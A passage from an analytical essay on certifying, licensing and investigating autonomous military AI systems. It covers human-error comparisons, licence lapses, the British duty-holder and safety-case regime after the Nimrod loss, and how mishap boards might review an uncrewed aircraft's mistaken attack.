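Lohn considers licensing AI as an operator a promising subject for research but not a near-term solution, and thinks that for now authorities should certify AI as software even when it does an operator's job. Pilots and nuclear plant operators qualify through examinations, supervised hours and continual fitness checks, all designed for human beings. Operators also differ from one another, so one person's weakness is unlikely to stop the whole profession from working. Identical copies of software can all fail at once, but a single very thorough examination also covers every copy. That examination could include a million simulated emergencies, far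 more than an air force could give each of its pilots.

The argument for deeper testing is strong, but software certification checks a program against requirements, and nobody has written down most of what a pilot is required to do. Fisher and colleagues point out that existing systems assume a trained operator will behave professionally. Many standards also assume that engineers can list every hazard in advance and that the list won't change during the system's life, which is unrealistic for a machine used in war.

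TALOS illustrates why neither approach is enough alone. It passed when Costello measured it against its contract, much as one certifies equipment, but failed when experienced officers judged its decisions as they would a pilot's. Yet those officers could not have found the mapping delay by questioning TALOS before a board. Engineers needed the flight data to trace the delay.

Fisher and colleagues separate three kinds of behaviour: automatic reactions, such as an autopilot's; rule-following, such as obeying the rules of the air; and what pilots call airmanship, which means acting on principle when no rule fits. Software certification suits the first two, because engineers can specify the behaviour they want and check for it. Airmanship needs something closer to a licence, with supervised experience, narrow initial permission and experienced people who can refuse to extend it. The certifying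 authority would still have to examine the whole machine, because an autopilot that works correctly will still carry out a bad decision.

### Cummings and the comparison with human error

Mary Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot, proposed "meaningful human certification" in Technology and Society. She asks whether a weapon makes fewer mistakes than a qualified pilot, and is less concerned with whether it resembles one.

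Campaigners against autonomous weapons usually demand "meaningful human control". Cummings finds the phrase too vague to be useful, since it could mean launching a missile from 4,000 miles away or watching the missile's camera feed with a few seconds left to call off the strike. People are bad at last-second decisions. Even someone paying full attention takes about half a second to react, and under pressure people overlook important information, as the pilots did in the 1994 shootdown. She concludes that people exercise the most meaningful control beforehand, when they decide which targets to attack and under what conditions.

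Her certification therefore has two layers. Senior commanders certify that a target is legitimate and state the conditions under which it remains so. Engineers and testers certify that the weapon can identify and engage that target better than a person could. She would also end American manufacturers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents, and require industry and the armed forces to prove that the weapon is safe.

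Cummings's support for an autonomous attack depends mainly on whether the target moves. For a building or bridge that planners have studied for days and mapped precisely, she thinks commanders should already prefer a Tomahawk cruise missile to a pilot. The missile can strike within metres of its target from over 1,000 miles away, and it matches the ground to stored images without using machine learning. She would not allow autonomous attacks on targets that move or appear unexpectedly with the technology of 2019. Image-recognition software of the time could misidentify a school bus lying on its side, and battlefields are full of vehicles in odd positions. She believes commanders would have a duty to use a future weapon if it proved better than people at such targets.

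Her example of a fixed target shows the limits of the distinction. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists, because planners using faulty maps had confused it with a warehouse about 500 yards away. A Tomahawk with the same coordinates would have hit the embassy just as accurately. Cummings acknowledges that people make mistakes in choosing targets and replies that at least it is clear who is accountable. But a building's use can change, so the certificate for a fixed target is reliable only if the information about who is inside is current.

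The weapons she would allow today are also less autonomous than her essay suggests. A person selects the building that a Tomahawk strikes, so under the Pentagon's directive the attack is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. Nearly all the disputed cases involve weapons she would not allow today. For those, the argument from human error shows that people do the job badly, but somebody still has to measure whether the machine does it better. *Human-controllable AI* (2025), which takes up her proposal and extends it to driverless cars, calls for workable standards for particular operations. Without them, officials cannot check whether a machine is "better than a human".

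### When a licence should lapse

A pilot who moves from Virginia to California adapts after a few flights. TALOS moved between the same two states with no relevant change to how it chose landing zones, and its record in Virginia did not predict its performance in the desert well. Under a licensing system, its permission to land unsupervised should have been suspended after the move until it passed new trials.

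The obvious way to fix the problem with brush is to retrain the software to ignore small shrubs, but the retrained version might also ignore a rock or a fence post of about the same size. The 33 landings in Virginia would no longer be good evidence that the software avoids obstacles, so its landing licence should lapse everywhere. The delay that engineers added before take-off is a much smaller change. It justifies repeating the take-off tests, including some where waiting is dangerous, but it gives no reason to doubt how the software judges a landing zone.

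A change should therefore void any part of the licence that depended on what changed. If engineers cannot tell which part that is, as often happens when they retrain a model, the whole licence should lapse. If the authority licensed the system to work with a particular human partner, replacing that partner should also count as a change.

Moving a weapon to a new theatre can void its licence even if its software has not changed. A munition might be trained to tell missile launchers from the lorries of one desert country, then moved to a farming region where lorries carry long irrigation pipes at an angle. The launchers look the same there, but the civilian lorries look different, so the error rate measured in the desert may no longer apply.

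The Navy already applies rules like these to its automatic carrier landings. According to Costello, each aircraft carrier's system needs a new certificate every 24 months, whether or not anything has changed. The Navy may also require a full recertification, which takes 30 to 40 flight hours, after a new type of aircraft starts using the system, engineers move or upgrade the equipment, or the ship is overhauled. The main standard requires 95% confidence that the average point where the aircraft's hook touches the deck lies within 15 feet of the ideal one. A fixed expiry date is useful because regular testing reveals gradual changes that nobody thought to report.

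Some changes during a mission happen too quickly for any authority to act. In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Collins and colleagues propose that a machine carry descriptions of its parts and of the limits under which it was certified, and continually compare them with what is happening. If a sensor that should report 20 times a second drops to 10, the machine could disregard the sensor, change the mission or alert an operator, but it could not renew its own certificate.

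Costello's simulations suggest how to set one such limit. He tried 729 combinations of radar and infrared error on an uncrewed aircraft tracking an approaching enemy, and derived equations that predict the error in its estimate of the enemy's position. Experts then decided how large that position error had to be to make it unsafe to let the aircraft choose when to retreat. This kind of monitoring works for faults that engineers have anticipated and can measure. But the helicopter's sensors were working properly when it rejected the sandbags, so such monitoring would not have led it to suspend itself. Someone who knew how Marines mark a landing zone had to notice that the licence no longer suited the place.

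## Britain's safety system: who answers for equipment that operates itself

A licence protects people only if someone withdraws it when conditions change. In the British armed forces, this can be the job of a *duty holder*, a named person who answers for the risk to life in a military activity and can order it to stop. The Ministry of Defence created the role after it lost an aircraft in 2006.

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft of 1960s design, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. Fuel had leaked onto a very hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), by the barrister who led the inquiry, traces the fire to 30 years of design changes, ageing parts, budget cuts and leaks that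 people had come to treat as normal.

Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (October 2009) made 84 recommendations. The ministry accepted 80 of them, including what the review called "an entirely new Duty Holder structure". The structure began in aviation and now covers certain high-risk activities in all the services.

### Who holds the risk

The current rules, in the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 5* (2026), set out four levels of duty holder, from the top down: executive (such as the Chief of the Defence Staff), senior (typically the head of a service), operating and delivery. Everyone below the top level receives a letter of appointment and must formally accept it. Duty holders need suitable training, direct access to the duty holder above them, and either the money to reduce the risk or enough influence over whoever controls that money.

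They supplement the legal duty of care that the armed forces, like any employer, have. A senior duty holder is personally responsible for making sure a safe system of work exists and has the resources it needs. Leaders appoint duty holders when regulations require it, or when an activity is justified but carries a credible and foreseeable risk to life that ordinary safety arrangements do not control well enough. The rules define a risk to life as one with "a high probability of resulting in a fatality". Read literally, this definition would exclude the Nimrod, which flew for decades before the fire, and a weapon that attacks the wrong boat once in 10,000 encounters.

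Duty holders must keep the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) and tolerable. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Safety Function Operating Model* (2026) explains that a risk is ALARP when any further safety measure would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. A risk is tolerable if society is willing to live with it to gain some benefit, provided somebody controls it properly.

If duty holders cannot reduce a risk to that level, they refer it upwards, ultimately to the Secretary of State for Defence. Meanwhile the activity should stop, unless ministers have already endorsed an overwhelming operational need for it. The rules also state that on operations a duty holder may be unable to stop a mission-critical activity. This is realistic, but it means duty holders have the least power to stop an activity in combat, where an autonomous weapon is most dangerous.

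### Two questions that become one

Duty holders need to know that equipment is *safe to operate* and that people *operate it safely*. Different organisations provide these two assurances. Spayne, Lacey and colleagues describe the Royal Navy's arrangement in *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?* Equipment authorities defend a safety case and obtain a certificate from the Naval Authority. Training authorities qualify the people, and commanding officers make sure that they follow their training. The US Navy divides the work similarly when it clears an aircraft and qualifies its pilot.

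*Operating itself safely* (Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, *Defence Studies*, 2025) uses the example of a handgun. Design and maintenance records show that the gun is safe to operate, and training shows that the soldier can judge when to fire. If software in the gun decides when to fire, that judgement becomes part of the equipment, and neither organisation has the means to assess it.

The naval engineering paper gives a grimmer example, in which a ship's AI detects a fire in a machinery space beside a leaking fuel valve. It estimates that the engineers inside can neither put the fire out nor escape before the fuel catches. It seals the compartment and releases a gas that removes the oxygen, which kills the engineers and saves the ship. An inspector can confirm that the valves close and the gas flows. The Navy trains chief engineers to make decisions like whether to close those valves, but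 its training schools have no way to examine a model that learned from millions of examples.

Spayne, a Royal Navy weapon engineer, and three colleagues at Cranfield University studied whether duty holders suit such systems. They reviewed the duty-holder rules alongside methods from fields such as space, medicine and cars, and interviewed 20 people from the ministry and industry. Most interviewees confused automation with autonomy, even though they knew systems such as the Phalanx gun in detail. Some developers had left out manual controls they expected never to need, and then had to add them or abandon their trials.

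Spayne and colleagues concluded that the structure works for conventional technology but is harder to apply to AI, whose behaviour can be as hard to predict as a person's. The training authorities lack the data scientists needed to validate a model's training data, and the equipment authorities cannot assess a learned model with their usual software ratings. Cranfield University's *Safe to operate itself safely* states that no policy exists for the area where the two kinds of assessment overlap.

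### A third certificate

The proposal would keep both existing answers and add a certificate that a system is "safe to operate itself safely" while in an autonomous state. Assessors would start with the individual computations and work outwards to the software and hardware, the whole platform, and the people and machines it will encounter. They would also examine the operating environment, the training data and the effect on people living nearby.

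Before the ministry bought anything, the organisation would define what it needs, map the setting, assess the risks, and then make a go/no-go decision on whether the system has to be autonomous at all, and in which parts. A system that went ahead would first get interim accreditation for a particular environment. Full accreditation would follow extensive use with consistently safe results, and the authority could withdraw it at any time. This process is close to evidence-based licensure, but puts more emphasis on considering whether to do without autonomy.

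The certificate covers a particular state of the ship because the same ship may be autonomous one day and crewed the next. In the paper's example, a small warship sails without a crew on routine passages and carries a full crew where an enemy might attack. The crew leaves before a nearly suicidal mission, and the ship fights by itself with its life support off. Assessors would therefore also have to examine the changes between states, including how well an operator understands the situation when taking back control.

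The proposal is more convincing about what to examine than about when to approve a system. It gives no figure for consistent performance and does not name the body that would issue the certificate. At the innermost layer, assessors are to assure every computation "where reasonably practicable", but in a large learned model that may be hardly any of them. Cranfield was still testing the framework in workshops when it described the project.

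Spayne and colleagues expect that some systems will never qualify. In 2024 they considered it unviable to buy systems that normally operate autonomously, largely because of the cost of assurance. They preferred to reserve autonomy for emergencies, such as when an operator is incapacitated. The US Air Force has since ordered uncrewed fighters, but people still choose those aircraft's targets, so the orders leave the question of cost open.

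### Part of a safety case for an uncrewed boat

Whichever certificate a system needs, the duty holder receives the evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers start with a claim about one use in one place and divide it into smaller claims until they can support each one directly. They explain why the evidence supports each claim and record what could still be wrong. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), an American proposal, similarly has engineers attach everything from the origin of the training data to cybersecurity reports to explicit claims.

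Suppose the Royal Navy wants an unarmed, uncrewed boat to hunt mines with sonar by day in a marked area off a foreign coast. The main claim in the boat's safety case is that the risk of killing someone in a collision is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The part of the case shown below uses invented figures.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The boat detects small craft early enough to avoid them |
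| Argument | It carries radar and a camera, which tend to fail in different conditions, so one will detect what the other misses |
| Evidence | 600 staged daylight approaches by small craft, none of them missed |
| Remaining doubt | All 600 approaches used the same three metal launches. Local fishermen use low wooden boats, which may reflect radar poorly, and the camera performs badly when it faces a low sun |

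By the formula from the interceptor example, 600 trials without a miss rule out a miss rate above 0.5%, at 95% confidence. If the boat meets two small craft a day, at a rate just under that limit it would still miss three or four a year. Most of them would steer clear, but a boat drifting while its crew sleeps would not move out of the way.

The remaining doubt is more serious than the number, because a wooden boat with the sun behind it could defeat both sensors at once, and both the claim and the argument would then fail. The duty holder could forbid work near sunrise and sunset, demand trials with wooden boats, or have engineers fit a thermal camera. If the camera costs £40,000 and would remove most of the danger, nobody could reasonably call the expense grossly disproportionate to a life, so the risk is not ALARP without it. Adding the camera would change how the autonomous boat combines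 its sensor data, so engineers would have to repeat some of the trials.

An armed boat would need the further claim that it does not attack fishing vessels. The argument would have the same structure, but an enemy who adapts would make the evidence much harder to gather.

### The ministry's rules for AI

The Ministry of Defence sets out its rules for AI in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. The ministry promised to review them at least every two years, but in early December 2026 the November 2024 text still appeared to be the latest public version.

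It accepts that nobody can guarantee error-free behaviour from AI, even in the conditions it was designed for. Teams must therefore define those conditions, limit what the system can do, and demonstrate its performance with confidence that matches the harm a failure could cause. They must test at the limits of those conditions and show that the system behaves safely outside them. After retraining, they must test old behaviours as well as new ones, because a model can lose abilities. If the doubts are too great, the ministry must not use AI for the task.

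Where AI takes over a person's work, the team may be able to argue that the risk is no greater than before. Existing performance targets may then still apply, under the principle of "Globally At Least Equivalent". This test is workable for planning a lorry's route, but for a weapon it has the same weakness as any benchmark based on average human performance.

The level of approval depends on an ethical risk rating, which combines the likelihood and severity of harm. The most serious cases go to the ministry's second most senior civil servant or, exceptionally, to ministers. The next most serious go to defence-wide committees, and the rest stay within the service or organisation concerned. AI that contributes to the use of force gets special attention.

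When teams rate the remaining risk, they must assume that their safeguards work as intended. A dangerous system could therefore be rated too low and go to a reviewer who is too junior. The standby rule for Patriot launchers in 2003 was such a safeguard, and a rating that assumed it worked would have seemed reassuring until a battery shot down the F/A-18.

JSP 936 also spreads responsibility more widely than duty holding does. Duty holders and operators share responsibility for what an AI does with other named people, who must answer for matters such as the quality of the training data. This is fair to a ship's captain, who cannot inspect a million training images. But after an accident, each person can blame somebody else's part of the work. The ministry tries to limit this by requiring each major organisation to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. When a system passes from its developers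 to its users, the receiving organisation's officer must understand and accept the risk.

The Pentagon relies on a panel of senior reviewers at two points, while a British duty holder answers for the risk for as long as the activity continues. The duty holder therefore has a better chance of learning about local conditions, such as fishermen using wooden boats. The American reviewers have a wider range of expertise and are less exposed to pressure from a unit that wants its equipment back. Britain's committees for high-risk AI provide some of that independence, so the two systems differ mainly in who remains responsible after approval.

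It is hard to judge how closely British practice matches the text. In its cover note, the ministry calls many of the requirements an "aiming point" because the supporting tools were unfinished. Part 2, the toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not available to the public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page for teams developing military AI. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) is devoted to the practical difficulties of applying Part 1.

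### Paper safety

The Nimrod also had a safety case. BAE Systems drew it up with the ministry's project team, the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser, and officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" in a passage reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The safety case left about 40% of the risks without a proper solution, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. Hardly anyone at the Nimrod's home base knew that the document existed.

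Haddon-Cave thinks such documents had become dangerous because they gave people a false sense of security. The people who wrote them set out to show that an aircraft was safe, which was also the answer the customer wanted, so they did not look hard for reasons why it might not be. Auditors checked that the writers had followed the process. An earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard many of the same complaints about the railways.

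Learned software makes this worse because there are more test results to choose from and fewer people who can challenge them. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), a report on workshops about certifying AI, describes the difficulty of devising objective criteria that would lead different auditors to the same verdict. Suppliers may also want to withhold details of their part of the assurance case to protect trade secrets.

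Even so, Haddon-Cave considers safety cases "invaluable" and wanted the ministry to keep them. He proposed calling them "risk cases" and making them short and easy to understand, with operators and maintainers playing a major part in writing them. John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two safety specialists at the University of York, had advised arguing that "the risks are controlled" rather than that the system is safe. Kelly adds that a case needs someone with the skill to challenge its assumptions. The ministry's 2026 rules still use the term "safety case", but the advice about involving operators is sound. Marines could have warned the testers of the TALOS helicopter about sandbags, and a local fisherman could warn testers about wooden boats.

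Haddon-Cave also wanted the ministry to stop outsourcing safety work. That is harder with AI, because the supplier often understands the model and its data far better than the ministry. JSP 936 tells teams that lack the expertise to bring in outside help and learn from it, which is a sensible but slow way to build expertise.

A safety case is also less prone to confirmation bias if the people writing it state in advance what would prove them wrong. If the minehunting boat missed small craft at the claimed limit of 0.5% of encounters, it would have less than a 4% chance of missing two or more in its first 60 encounters, or about a month's work. The case could therefore require the duty holder to suspend the boat after a second miss. Somebody would have to compare the boat's log with an independent record, such as data from a shore radar, because the boat cannot log a vessel it never detected.

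## Reviewing a machine's error as a human's would be reviewed

A duty holder who suspends an uncrewed boat after its second miss must eventually decide whether to return it to service. Armed forces often make that decision about people. Under the second half of the certification proposal, they would treat an autonomous system's errors the same way, investigating and correcting them and then returning the system to service instead of automatically withdrawing it.

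### Who has argued for this

Officers and engineers have mostly defended parts of the idea. In *Joint Force Quarterly*, Hall warns that troops will not trust, and so will not use, an autonomous weapon that fails to do what it should, but he does not discuss how such a weapon might return to service. Search comes closer, because he wants operators to judge an aircraft's surprising behaviour on its merits and wants the resulting updates to reach the whole fleet. But his examples are odd turns and patrol routes, which are much easier to forgive than choosing the wrong target.

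*Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* argues more generally that testers may have to accept some risk and some failures, provided the system fails "gracefully", without causing harm or endangering the wider operation. It draws on Jane Pinelis, who led AI testing at the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. An aircraft that gets lost and flies home meets that condition, but the principle doesn't cover the errors that matter most, such as an attack on an ambulance.

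For those errors, the argument depends on a comparison with people. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, attributes about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. The United States kept using soldiers and pilots despite these errors, so it seems consistent to be similarly patient with machines. Ramos (2026), who has experience of such errors, disagrees. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, he recalls his Ranger platoon's fighting in Afghanistan in 2009 and argues for human judgment.

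People may also have little patience with a machine's errors. Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthy Autonomy*, another study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, expect the public, the law and the troops to hold autonomous systems to higher standards than humans. This is partly justified, because copies of a program can all fail together, though some of it may be prejudice.

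### How the US Air Force reviews a mishap

After a serious accident, the US Air Force may run two kinds of investigation. A *safety investigation* is meant only to prevent future mishaps, while a *legal investigation* serves every other purpose, including discipline and lawsuits. The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Investigations and Reports* (2021) applies the same safety procedure to crewed and uncrewed aircraft. Friendly fire requires both investigations. Under the Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011), the commander of the forces in the region must order the legal investigation, and the people who conduct the safety investigation may not work on the legal one.

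Keeping the safety investigation separate from the legal one encourages witnesses to talk. A safety investigator can promise confidentiality to a reluctant witness, and the Air Force may not use that testimony to punish anyone unless the witness lied. Air Combat Command's *Air Force Safety and Mishap Investigations* explains that the safety board writes its report in two parts. The factual part goes to the legal board, whose own report is public. The confidential testimony and the safety board's deliberations stay inside the Air Force.

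An interim board starts by securing evidence. It keeps witnesses apart, asks them only what happened or what they saw, and collects flight recorders, radar data and training records. It has to work quickly, because a recorder that stays powered after a crash can overwrite the useful data in as little as 30 minutes. A second board then works out the sequence of events. To check the sequence, board members start with the last finding and ask whether the one before it explains why it happened.

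Under the Air Force's rules, a *cause* is a deficiency whose correction would probably have prevented the mishap or reduced the harm. Naming a cause does not assign blame. If a pilot acted reasonably in the circumstances, the board must not list the pilot's action as a cause. The board should also "almost never" list an object as a cause. When a part breaks, the cause lies with whoever should have prevented the failure, unless they did everything one could reasonably expect. The board must consider remedies in a fixed order of preference: a design change, a safety device, a warning device, and then training or procedures. It may not recommend reminding people to do their jobs properly.

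The board also has no say in whether the pilot flies again. The pilot's commander decides that.

### The same steps for an aircraft that chose its own target

In a hypothetical case, an air force has 200 identical uncrewed aircraft, certified to find and attack mobile missile launchers in a marked area. One attacks an allied army's bridge-laying truck and kills two soldiers. The truck had stopped with its folding bridge half raised, at about the angle of a launch rail.

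The commander must decide what to do with the other 199 aircraft before anyone knows the cause of the error, whereas a pilot's return to duty is decided last and concerns one person. Grounding all the aircraft prevents a repeat but gives the enemy's launchers more freedom to fire. The commander might instead let the aircraft keep searching but require a person to approve each attack, or keep them away from allied units.

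To preserve the evidence after a system attacks a truck in error, technicians cut the power, copy the recorder's data and seal an exact copy of the software, including anything it stored during the mission. If the software learns in service, they must also stop it learning, or investigators will examine a different program from the one that made the error.

To replay the attack, engineers feed the recorded sensor data into the sealed copy of the system on a test bench. If the copy attacks again, they can repeat the event as often as they like. Human testimony is less stable. One of the F-15 pilots who shot down two U.S. Black Hawk helicopters in 1994 changed his account of an electronic reply within nine days.

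A replay shows only that the same input leads to the same choice. Engineers then rebuild the scene in simulation and on a test range, and lower the bridge slightly, change the sun's angle or turn the truck. They might find that the software attacks whenever the bridge is at 20 to 40 degrees and the truck is side-on. The commander can use that result before anyone has explained it.

The board traces the error back to its causes. The software mistook the truck for a launcher because its training pictures included no bridge-layers. Engineers had omitted them because the air force's list of vehicles covered only enemy and civilian types, and testers had used the same list. Nobody had told the aircraft's planners that an allied engineer unit had moved into the area.

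"The software misidentified the truck" would not be an adequate finding under the US Air Force's rules, since software is presumably an object. The board would have to ask who compiled the list, who approved it and who failed to report the move. This part of the human procedure is worth keeping, because a finding of "machine error" can end an inquiry too early, just as "pilot error" can. For serious failures involving a system, the board must also establish whether the office that bought it had already identified the hazard.

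The rule about reasonable conduct needs some adaptation. Investigators could show the recording to experienced crews who do not know what happened. If most of them also identify a launcher, a better recognition program may not help much, and the remedy is probably better sensors or better communication with allies. If none of them does, the fault is more likely in the software. The software could still be as good as a crew overall, or better, because it might avoid other mistakes that crews make. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* notes that automation can reduce human error while introducing new kinds of mistake.

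Retraining the software on pictures of bridge-layers would correct the error through a design change. A transponder on allied trucks, which the aircraft must check before attacking, would be a safety device. Telling bridge crews to lower their bridges would be a procedure, the least preferred kind of remedy, but the commander can order it within the hour while engineers work on something better.

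**Testing the correction.** The less often the error appeared, the more replays testers need to check the correction. If the old software attacked in one replay out of five, an ineffective correction would still have a 4% chance of passing 14 replays in a row. If it attacked in one out of fifty, testers need 149 clean replays to bring that chance below 5%. These replays test only this scene, and testers must also repeat older tests in case retraining has damaged something else.

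A commander can decide alone to return a pilot to duty after an error. When a model is retrained, however, the officials who certified the old software need to approve the new version, much as technical authorities did for the YFQ-42A's corrected autopilot. Returning the aircraft to duty therefore requires a new certification, though possibly a small one.

### What the aircraft must record

All of this requires good records. Porter and colleagues propose a "built-in infrastructure for recording data". Each system would record data about itself, and a secure network would collect, store and distribute the records. Testers could then learn from exercises and combat missions that they would otherwise never see, and developers could use the records to improve the whole fleet.

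The US military already studies flight recordings before anything goes wrong. Under a Department of Defense instruction (2017), it combines them with observations and voluntary reports to make flying safer. But speeds, altitudes and control movements mostly show what an aircraft did, which is not enough to review its decision to attack.

| Record | What investigators can do with it |
|---|---|
| Original sensor data, with exact times | Replay the scene as the software received it |
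| Software version, settings and learned parameters | Run the same program |
| Stored memory and any random numbers used | Get the same choice from the same scene |
| Each object detected, with its label and score | Separate a recognition error from a bad choice of action |
| Options considered and limits in force | Check whether a safer option was available |
| Messages, and what the operator's screen showed | Assess what people knew and did |

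These records take up a lot of space. One uncompressed high-definition colour camera running at 30 frames a second produces about 670 gigabytes an hour. Ordinary video compression shrinks that greatly by discarding fine detail, but a learned model may have reacted to that detail, in which case the replay will not reproduce the error. The aircraft could keep everything from the few minutes before each weapon release and a thinner record of the rest. Investigators would then learn less about near misses that could have warned them, such as a bridge-layer that the software almost attacked.

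A loitering munition is a worse problem because it destroys its own recorder when it hits something. It could transmit its records during flight, but not if the enemy is jamming its radio, and jamming is one of the main reasons for making it autonomous. Commanders may therefore have the least evidence about the weapons that operate with the least supervision.

Investigators also need permission to use what they recover, since even a perfect recording is of limited use if they aren't allowed to run the decision software. Porter and colleagues want the government to own rights to that software and the data it generates. They report that suppliers' trade-secret claims have already made several otherwise transparent systems opaque to testers.

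### Complete logs without an explanation

*An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (Conn, Assaad and Tessier, 2025) explains that causes are hard to trace partly because the parts of such a system depend on one another. An error in one part can lead to errors in others, and the connections are not always direct. The paper recommends aviation's approach, in which investigators examine the system's whole life, because the main failure may have occurred during design, long before the visible one.

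Errors in learned software are also hard to explain. In the bridge-layer case, lowering the bridge would have prevented the attack. Engineers may find that changing the sun's position or parking the truck ten metres further from the trees would have prevented it too. Each condition contributed to the attack, but together they do not explain why the software classifies this combination as a launcher. That classification comes from millions of parameters acting together, and engineers can log every one without finding a specific error.

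The US Air Force lets a board list two or three probable causes and, in rare cases, report that the cause is unknown. These options suit cases where evidence is missing, such as an aircraft lost at sea. With learned software, a board may have all the evidence and still be unable to explain the error.

Engineers can sometimes correct a fault without understanding it. If the retrained software ignores bridge-layers in thousands of varied scenes, that is good evidence that the fault is fixed for bridge-layers. But without an explanation, nobody knows which other objects trigger the fault. If the software reacts to any long object at that angle, it may also attack drilling rigs and fire engines with raised ladders. Testers should therefore try many objects that resemble the truck, and officials should approve a narrower range of uses while the cause remains unclear.

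Some safety specialists doubt that accidents usually have a single root cause. Cook's *How Complex Systems Fail* argues that a catastrophe requires several small failures, each necessary but none sufficient alone. The bridge-layer case fits this description, since it took a gap in the training pictures, an unreported move and a half-raised bridge. The board still has to choose what to correct first. Filling the gap in the pictures would do more than correcting one missed message, because it protects every bridge-layer and not just one unit on one day.

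### Two hundred copies

Suppose engineers had estimated before the attack that each of the 200 aircraft had a 1% chance of error in this situation. That figure could mean that the aircraft would err independently, like 200 people who each have a 1% chance of a lapse, or that there was a 1% chance the software had a flaw that would make every copy err.

If all 200 aircraft meet the situation once, the expected number of errors is two in both cases (200 × 0.01 = 2), but the likely outcomes are very different.

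| Outcome | Independent errors | Shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 13% | 99% |
| At least one error | 87% | 1% |
| Ten or more errors | About 1 in 25,000 | 1% |
| 200 errors | Practically impossible | 1% |

The two fleets are equally safe on average, but an air force can investigate two mistaken attacks and carry on, whereas 200 in one night could destroy an allied force or end an alliance. The risk of such common-mode failure is the best reason to hold software to a higher standard than each person it replaces. People who share the same training can also make the same mistake, as the Patriot crews of 2003 might have done wherever they were posted.

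The table assumes that all the aircraft meet the situation before anyone can react. If they meet it one at a time, and the commander stops the fleet after the first error, a shared flaw causes one mistaken attack instead of 200, and the expected number of mistaken attacks falls from 2 to 0.01. Stopping the fleet would help much less if the errors were independent, because the first one would reveal no hidden flaw to correct. A shared flaw can therefore do less harm than independent errors if the first error is reviewed before the next can occur.

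An error can be reviewed only if someone notices it. If ten aircraft a day each mistake a vehicle with a half-raised bridge for a launcher and attack it, and it takes three days to discover the error, the flaw causes 30 mistaken attacks. In wartime, discovery might take longer. The aircraft will record each attack as a success, so someone has to compare their records with reports from the ground.

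A flaw that appears every time a situation occurs is easier to catch in testing than a random one. A single trial of that situation will reveal it, whereas testers need about 300 trials for a 95% chance of catching an error that occurs independently in 1% of trials. But testers have to think of including the situation, such as a half-raised bridge.

An air force could also run different software on each half of the fleet. If each program has a 1% chance of a flaw, the chance of some mass error rises to about 2%, but each flaw affects only 100 aircraft. The chance that all 200 err falls to 1 in 10,000 if the flaws are independent, but in experiments, separately written programs have often failed on the same inputs. Buying from two manufacturers does not guarantee separate software. According to Search, all variants of the Collaborative Combat Aircraft share an autonomy core, although different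 companies supply their mission software.

### Fear, speed and the enemy

Investigators of human error spend much effort easing people's fear of speaking openly. In an article from Kirtland Air Force Base, Major General Sean Choquette, the Air Force's chief of safety, says that keeping safety information confidential "protects open discussion and deliberation". Software needs no such protection, and engineers can examine every step of its record, but the people who made it do have something to fear, because their company could lose its contract over a damaging admission. The Air Force can extend promises of confidentiality to contractors who designed, built or maintained the equipment, which suggests that it expects them to hold back too. Replacing the pilot with software may therefore mean that investigators have trouble getting frank accounts from the supplier instead of the squadron.

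Errors can be corrected much faster in machines than in people. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that most aircraft maintainers used to learn safety boards' lessons only when the public accident report appeared months later, with some of the relevant information missing. Most had not signed the agreements that would have let them see the confidential findings, and the Air Force now hopes all 80,000 will sign. A software update could reach 200 aircraft overnight, but a mistake in the update could spread just as fast. Installing the update on a few aircraft first would limit the damage but slow the correction somewhat.

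Nobody can punish or deter a machine, but the loss to safety is small because engineers can change its behaviour directly, while punishing a pilot only gives other pilots a reason to be careful. Punishment also has other purposes. The families of the two dead soldiers may want someone to admit fault and bear a consequence, and retraining a model will not give them either.

The comparison with human error is weakest when an enemy can exploit the error. Hall notes that autonomous systems can be deceived in ways that people cannot, because they lack common sense and a general frame of reference for recognising faulty data. A pilot who has mistakenly hit a bridge-layer will look more carefully at the next one, but software will repeat the mistake until it is repaired. An enemy who learns of the flaw could fix angled poles to lorries near allied troops or a hospital to draw an attack.

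Porter and colleagues recommend measuring how quickly an enemy can learn to exploit a system and how quickly its developers can respond. The YFQ-42A stopped flying for about six weeks after its crash. If a bridge-layer review took as long and the enemy needed one week to build the decoys, then for five weeks the air force would have to restrict its aircraft or risk more deaths. The air force therefore needs both a good review after the first error and a restriction that it can impose at once and keep in place while engineers work.

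Deciding what to keep secret also becomes harder when a machine makes the error. A public report that a pilot was tired and misread a display gives an enemy little to use, but one that gives the exact angle of the bridge could show an enemy how to cause the error again. Withholding everything would leave allies unable to protect their own trucks, and the same conflict would affect the incident repository that some senators want. The air force could announce the error and the harm promptly, warn allies privately about the conditions, and publish those conditions once every aircraft has the correction.

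### Who answers for a certified system

Suppose the aircraft had passed its tests, officials had approved it, and the commander had used it within the approved limits. In Breaking Defense's *When AI makes a fatal mistake, who's to blame?* (2024), Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force and a former human rights lawyer, said the laws of war were clear enough. He was less sure whether to hold the user, the designer, the tester or someone in the chain of command accountable.

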